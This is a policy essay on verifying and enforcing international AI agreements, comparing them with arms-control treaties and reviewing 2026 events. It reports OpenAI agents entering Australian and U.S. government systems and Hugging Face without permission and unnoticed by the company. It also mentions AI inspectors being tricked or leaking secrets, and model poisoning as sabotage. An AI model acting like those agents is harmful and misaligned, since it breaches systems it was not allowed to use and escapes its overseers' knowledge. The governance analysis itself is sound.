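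All these methods check physical things or records, but some promises leave very little of either to check. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work. An inspector who saw that a weapon required an officer's permission could not be sure that its owner would leave the software unchanged in a war.

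### Inspectors who can keep a secret

States also refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that the information a state gathers to check an agreement can also help it spy. An inspector in an AI data center might find out how a company trains its models, which buildings do military work and how quickly the country could assemble more computing power.

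Shulman's suggestion of AI inspectors that could report only treaty violations could avoid this problem. A human inspector can remember what he has seen and tell his government. The host country could keep an AI inspector inside the building, examine every message before it left, and delete the system afterward.

Scher proposes something similar for AI companies. An AI would read a company's code, experiment records and research documents, and report only a finding, such as that a program contains a new training method. The inspecting side would have to be sure that the AI reviewed all the code, could not be tricked, and had not been designed to overlook violations. The host would have to be sure that the AI was not leaking secrets hidden in its findings. Both sides would therefore need to trust the AI more than they trust each other. Scher and Thiergart thought such systems would be very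 useful but would depend on favorable developments in AI. If countries adopt the treaty because nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliable, they will have to use simpler systems with narrower tasks for inspections.

Ordinary software can already do a small part of this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each side could inspect a program, run it on private data belonging to more than one of them, and see the result without seeing the others' data. They relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data while the chip processes it.

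Harack thought this was probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For secrets of that kind he proposed a more elaborate procedure:

1. While a state's chips work, they produce short codes that identify the data they are using without revealing it.
2. The state later takes the data to a data center that both sides guard.
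3. The codes prove that these are the original data.
4. An agreed program tests the data and releases only the result.

The tests may also need protection, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass. Harack expected building a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

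In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubted that any verification technique would completely avoid leaking secrets. Even a series of simple reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. A state that fears this will reveal less. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Daley proposed measuring in advance how much each method leaks and how much cheating it would miss, so that politicians could not keep inventing new technical objections.

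His example comes from the nuclear test ban talks. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so negotiators discussed visits to suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, rather than a seismological finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Better AI inspectors would not have settled the disagreement, although inspectors that kept secrets might have made seven visits easier for the Soviet Union to accept.

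### What the weapons treaties allow inspectors to do

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under the nuclear treaties, states first declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and inspectors then check those declarations. Inspection works much better at declared sites than elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. An AI treaty that began with a list of declared data centers would have the same weakness.

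The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes went further with each other. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. This method would suit a chip factory well, because a chip factory has few gates and inspectors can count its products.

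Rivals have usually checked compliance with arms-control agreements themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 such agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements they did so under about half, and international bodies did the rest, usually with access to wider areas. The two countries that matter most for AI could therefore inspect each other without first creating a common authority.

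Countries in an AI agreement would need to continue to want inspections. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons relied on visits to each other's bases until Russia suspended its participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests using remote sensing in a future agreement because Russia opposes intrusive visits. No comparable substitute for on-site inspections would show what an AI chip is computing.

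The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the strongest rights on paper. A member has no right to refuse a surprise inspection that another member demands. No member has ever demanded one, as Scher notes, even though the treaty's own investigators found that the Syrian air force used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined. States may fear that an inspection would find nothing and that the accused state would then demand one in return. An AI treaty would probably do better with frequent routine visits, because they don't involve an accusation.

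The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspection. Daley attributes this partly to the technology, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant that houses it may contain trade secrets. Negotiators tried to add inspections through a protocol but disagreed about commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001 but, contrary to some accounts, never left the convention.

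A building with 100,000 chips is as easy to see as a missile silo, but like a fermenter that can be used to make biological weapons, it can serve harmless customers one day and a weapons program the next. The record of the missile and biological weapons treaties therefore supports limiting the size of AI projects more than limiting their purpose.

### Enforcement by states that remain separate

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, suggest that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. Daley cautions that it cannot create an interest in restraint. To deter a state that would gain from cheating, there must also be a penalty. If cheating is worth *G* to the state and the others would detect it with probability *d*, the penalty must exceed *G*/*d*. For example, if inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty must be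 more than five times the gain.

This formula assumes that the penalty will still hurt the violator when it arrives. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement afterward, but that a secret advance in AI might leave the violator strong enough to withstand any sanctions. Daley likewise argues that a regime that detects a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Penalties must therefore take effect while the project is still under way.

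Export controls have the advantage of acting in advance. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they can keep nearly any smaller country from building a leading AI system. They can slow China but not stop it, because China makes some chips of its own and still gets some foreign ones. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes one gap in the controls, which drew attention in September 2026 after a report on the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Nobody could use the same controls against the United States, although China refines most of the rare-earth metals that American industry needs and could restrict those.

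An export ban also weakens the threat of withholding chips, because a country that already cannot buy them has less to lose by refusing a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how buyers used the chips, they could allow sales for harmless purposes and block only the rest. Buyers would then risk losing their supply if they cheated. The same reasoning applies to other benefits, such as shared medical AI or access to the best existing models. Access to these benefits might be enough for most countries, but it would matter less to a great power that could develop its own.

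Wider trade sanctions put more at stake. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Such a threat might persuade a great power to negotiate if it already saw some benefit in slowing down. But sanctions between large economies hurt both sides, and China can make threats too. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably accept a recession rather than slow down.

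Sabotage is the only method that could physically stop a great power without its consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made it central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected each great power to hold back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could disable the project, and they called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Besides cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, MIRI lists "model poisoning" (corrupting a model or its training data) and the destruction of chip supply chains.

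The threat works best against a few very large sites like those of 2026, and it gives every state a reason to disperse its sites or put them underground, which would also make them harder for inspectors to find. A strike leaves the researchers and any copies of the model intact, so it may delay the work by only months. Each attack on a nuclear-armed country also risks a war, so the threat is hard to believe unless the attacker fears the AI more than the war. MIRI thinks that monitoring and limits on AI infrastructure could both help, and compares such agreements to the START nuclear treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. States with such agreements would have less need for sabotage, but they could still threaten it against a member that withdrew.

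Together, these measures could probably control most of the world if the United States and China both supported them. They could not force either country to comply, but they could slow one that refused and make its refusal more expensive and more dangerous.

A world government would have to search for hidden chips with the same satellites, power records and informers. However, its officers could enter any building without another state's permission, and no region would have an army to keep them out. Those powers would help considerably in finding a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, which outsiders can hardly detect. But the United States and China would first have to hand over their forces, and a great power able to refuse inspectors could also refuse to do that.

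## Do states act only after a disaster? The record up to 2026

Great powers have sometimes accepted limits that nobody could have forced on them. If they do so only after a disaster or a narrow escape has frightened them, as some writers on AI expected, an agreement on AI will have to wait for one too. Nine cases since the First World War help to test that claim:

| Case | Disaster or near-disaster first? | How long agreement took | Who stayed out | Sovereignty given up |
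|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919 | Yes, the First World War | 7 months from the armistice | The United States; Germany and the Soviet Union at first | Little, since most decisions needed unanimity |
| United Nations, 1945 | Yes, the Second World War | 20 months from the Allies' Moscow Declaration | Almost nobody in the long run | Members must obey the Security Council, but five states have a veto |
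| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No agreement | The Soviet Union | None; the plan asked for control of mines and atomic plants |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nearly, the Cuban missile crisis | 9 months from the crisis, almost 5 years from the first talks | France and China | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No | 3 years from a UN resolution | China, until 1983 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; territorial claims in space |
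| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No single one | 6½ years from a UN resolution | India, Israel and Pakistan | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Yes, Chernobyl | 5 months | No major nuclear power | The right to keep quiet about some accidents |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Environmental damage, but no sudden disaster | 13 years from the first warning | China and India at first | Control over production of certain chemicals |
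| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | No | 9 years from the first proposal | Iran and North Korea, among others | One kind of weapon |

States reached four of the eight agreements without being prompted by a war, a crisis or an accident, so they do sometimes act in advance. But they may give up important powers only after a disaster, or act much faster after one.

### After the world wars

Both attempts at a general world organization followed world wars, and in both the strongest states kept the right to refuse. Members of the League of Nations promised to take serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council before going to war, but the Council needed unanimity for most important decisions. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty that created the League, so the United States never joined. Japan, Germany and Italy later left.

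The founders of the United Nations went further and gave its Security Council the power to make binding decisions, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain insisted on a veto, which they shared with France and China. Two wars that killed tens of millions of people therefore led to an organization that can compel weak states but none of those five. Diplomats signed its charter in June 1945, about six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, when very few people knew that an atomic bomb was being built.

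### The Baruch Plan

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan.

Most of the Baruch Plan came from a group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could not control the bomb, because producing electricity and making weapons required much the same plants, and a state could switch from one to the other. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among many countries, so that if a state seized those on its soil, the others would be alerted and would have plants on their own soil to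 fall back on. Baruch added a rule that no state could use a veto to escape punishment.

The plan amounted to a partial political unification, because in this one field states would have come under an authority they could not lawfully defy. It failed largely over the order of the steps. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union, which had none, would have opened its territory and given up its own project before then. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons, destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out controls later. The United States would then have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

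At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians still argue about whether either government wanted the plan to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Both governments knew the danger because they had seen what the bomb did to a city, but seeing it also made each of them want to have the bomb.

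The order of steps should be less of a problem for AI as long as the leading country is only months ahead, because both sides can stop at roughly the same point. If only one country had a superintelligence, the two would face the same problem the United States and the Soviet Union faced in 1946.

### Agreements that came before a disaster

States find it easiest to give up weapons they do not much want. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, but missiles based on land and in submarines already did the same job better, and the treaty allows them to pass through space on the way to their targets. States also gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed the ban in 1986, before any army had made much use of such weapons. States agreed on it in 1995, the year a Chinese company began advertising a portable model. The ban covers only lasers designed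 to blind people permanently, so armies can keep other lasers that may blind people by accident, and there are no inspectors to enforce it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more. Most of its members agreed to go without nuclear weapons and opened their nuclear plants to inspectors. The Cuban crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964 had alarmed governments, but forecasts mattered too. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The treaty shows that states can accept a serious limit because of something that has not happened yet. However, the two governments that did most to draft it kept their own weapons, and three of the states that most wanted the bomb stayed out and built it. By contrast, a treaty to stop dangerous AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

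The major powers did limit themselves in the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. The hole frightened the public, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that it played no part in the talks because scientists had not yet explained it. Members agreed to cut production of the gases and stop trading them with countries that stayed out. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer members set up a fund to help with the cost.

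This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that governments will act on a forecast. It is also an easy case, because companies were developing substitutes for the gases, while nobody has a substitute that would satisfy a government that wants superintelligence. A country that cheated could also gain some sales but not military supremacy.

### Whether disasters speed things up

Agreement came within nine months of the armistice, the Cuban crisis and Chernobyl. Agreements with no disaster behind them took between three and thirteen years, but those times are counted from the first warning or proposal. Because the starting points differ, the figures don't show that disasters save years.

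American, Soviet and British diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis. When they met in Moscow in July 1963, they reached agreement in less than two weeks, partly because they left out underground tests, which had caused most of the disagreement. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Something similar happened after Chernobyl. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania had led experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency to write voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Negotiators then turned the guidelines into two conventions, which states adopted that September, seven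 years after Three Mile Island.

In both cases the disaster pushed governments to finish work that was already well advanced. The Baruch Plan was also well advanced, but it conflicted with what one of the two main powers wanted, and alarm could not resolve that conflict.

If AI needs a similar period of preparation, diplomats started late. The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Suppose the computing needed to train a given model kept falling by a factor of three a year, the rate that MIRI's treaty team used. If an AI treaty took six and a half years, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a developer could train that model with less than a thousandth of the original computing by the time states signed.

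Nine cases are too few to give reliable odds, and people chose them knowing how they turned out. The list contains hardly any failures, because people remember treaties more easily than dangers that governments ignored and that came to nothing. Agreement therefore followed four of the five disasters and all four of the cases without one, which would absurdly mean that disasters make agreement slightly less likely. A fair test would also include disasters after which states did little. Covid-19, for example, killed millions of people, but the pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 gives the organization no power to order governments to do anything, and the United States took no part.

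Deciding what counts as a near-disaster also involves hindsight. The table lists the Cuban crisis as the cause of the test ban, but a defender of the crisis claim could also credit the Cuban crisis with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The OpenAI incidents and the White House commitment

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs and using websites. In 2026, several agents belonging to OpenAI, a leading American developer, entered computer systems without permission. In June, one of them reached non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In July, agents in an OpenAI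 test hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also taken public information from the U.S. Census Bureau and from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's passwords, seen private information or changed anything there. The agents also made a more serious attempt on an Education Department site, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, described as an attempted hack. DiMolfetta noted that former officials had warned of such intrusions in August.

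These incidents did little damage compared with any of the historical disasters. They are still worrying because, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), nobody at OpenAI knew about the visits to the American sites when they happened. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) credits Transluce, an independent laboratory, with discovering the visits. Görgen, a critic of the industry, also reports that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox.

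The American government responded on September 29 with a voluntary agreement. President Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to:

- monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow their makers' intentions;
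- give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems;
- have outsiders audit these controls;
- have an independent committee at board level review the reports.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The White House announced no way to enforce it. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports and the committee belongs to each company's own board. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitment a start.

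Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. The courts may act sooner than Congress, since a legal group has sued OpenAI under a California anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face incident.

States adopted two binding conventions within about five months of Chernobyl, but about five months after the Hugging Face hack they had adopted none on AI. The comparison is harsh, because Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe. Still, it fits the view that small accidents do not frighten governments enough, and it does not support the hope that the first visible loss of control would produce binding rules.

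Legislators passed the existing binding rules in response to forecasts and smaller harms, without waiting for a disaster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. California passed a narrower law in September 2025.

### Calls for control at the United Nations and in Paris

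The incidents dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes that week from the perspective of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. On September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the Hugging Face hack. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. A day later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland asked for stronger controls.

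On September 23, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading with the UN to control a technology they were building themselves. Companies rarely ask for international rules, and this request weakens the old expectation that industry would lobby against any control. The companies may also hope for rules that suit them. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, which would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents.

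President Trump, as described earlier, used the same UN meeting to reject any global scheme to control AI.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signers. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. With the two leading countries absent, the call will mainly affect companies that had mostly made similar promises already.

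Guterres went further on November 23. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Of the eight agreements above, only the League, the test ban and the accident conventions took less than a year, and only if counted from the war, crisis or accident that came before them. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

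A narrower treaty may have better prospects. Aguirre's institute reported that in September ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin that November. They wanted to negotiate under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two sides discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) gives no details of what they discussed.

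Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, went better. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

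*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording each government published. The two texts match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines far more capable than people.

On November 10, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also reports that when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because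 he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

The alert channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after a crisis in which urgent messages sometimes took many hours to arrive. It also partly resembles the 1986 accident convention, but the convention lists what a government must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident. As of November 17, neither the American nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

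A government can also pass on only what it knows, so even a perfect hotline would not have provided a warning about the Census Bureau. In 2026 the company involved sometimes did not know what its own agents had done, and the White House commitment does not require companies to report incidents to the government.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described their hour-long conversation as warm. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump again opposed global rules.

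Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military actions by itself. In the same interview he argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

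Trump rejected a global scheme at the UN on September 22 but accepted a two-country dialogue three days later, so his refusal does not extend to every agreement. China wants both the dialogue and a global scheme. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said that the UN should be the main channel. China gives up little by taking this position while the United States blocks the UN route, so it is hard to tell how much restraint Xi would accept if Trump changed his mind.

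### Promises, duties and unification

A promise matters more if something happens to those who break it, and few of the steps of late 2026 meet that test:

| Step, 2026 | Who took it | What it asks for | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN declaration, September 21 | 22 countries | Human control of AI | No |
| Dialogue and alert channel, September 25 | The United States and China | Talks and warnings | No treaty |
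| White House commitment, September 29 | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | No |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No |
| Chip restrictions, November 16 | The United States | Less access to advanced chips for China | Yes, under American law |
| Understanding on military AI, November 19 | The United States and China | Human involvement in major military decisions | No treaty |

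The only binding measure in the table restricts a rival, China, without limiting what American companies may build. China is likely to respond by making more of its own chips. Bessent said that China was already ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, because it wanted to build up its own supply. Nonbinding statements can still lead to binding rules. The test ban began with talks, and the accident conventions began as voluntary guidelines. But statements can also take the place of rules, if leaders sign them mainly to show that they have acted.

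None of these steps moves the world towards political unification. No government has agreed to obey an outside body, let inspectors into its data centers or give up its right to leave. The independent oversight Guterres requested could become a supranational agency if it had powers to inspect and punish, but he was asking separate states to create it. Only the European Union's members have given a common body the power to enforce rules on advanced AI. They did this as part of a union that took decades to form, and they excluded military uses from the act.

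The United States and China could bind the rest of the world without a new institution if Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes in the Security Council. In Resolution 1540, the Council ordered every state to help keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could likewise order every state to prevent certain AI training runs, whether or not that state agreed. The order would be hard to enforce against any of the five permanent members, but smaller states that refused to comply would at least be breaking international law.
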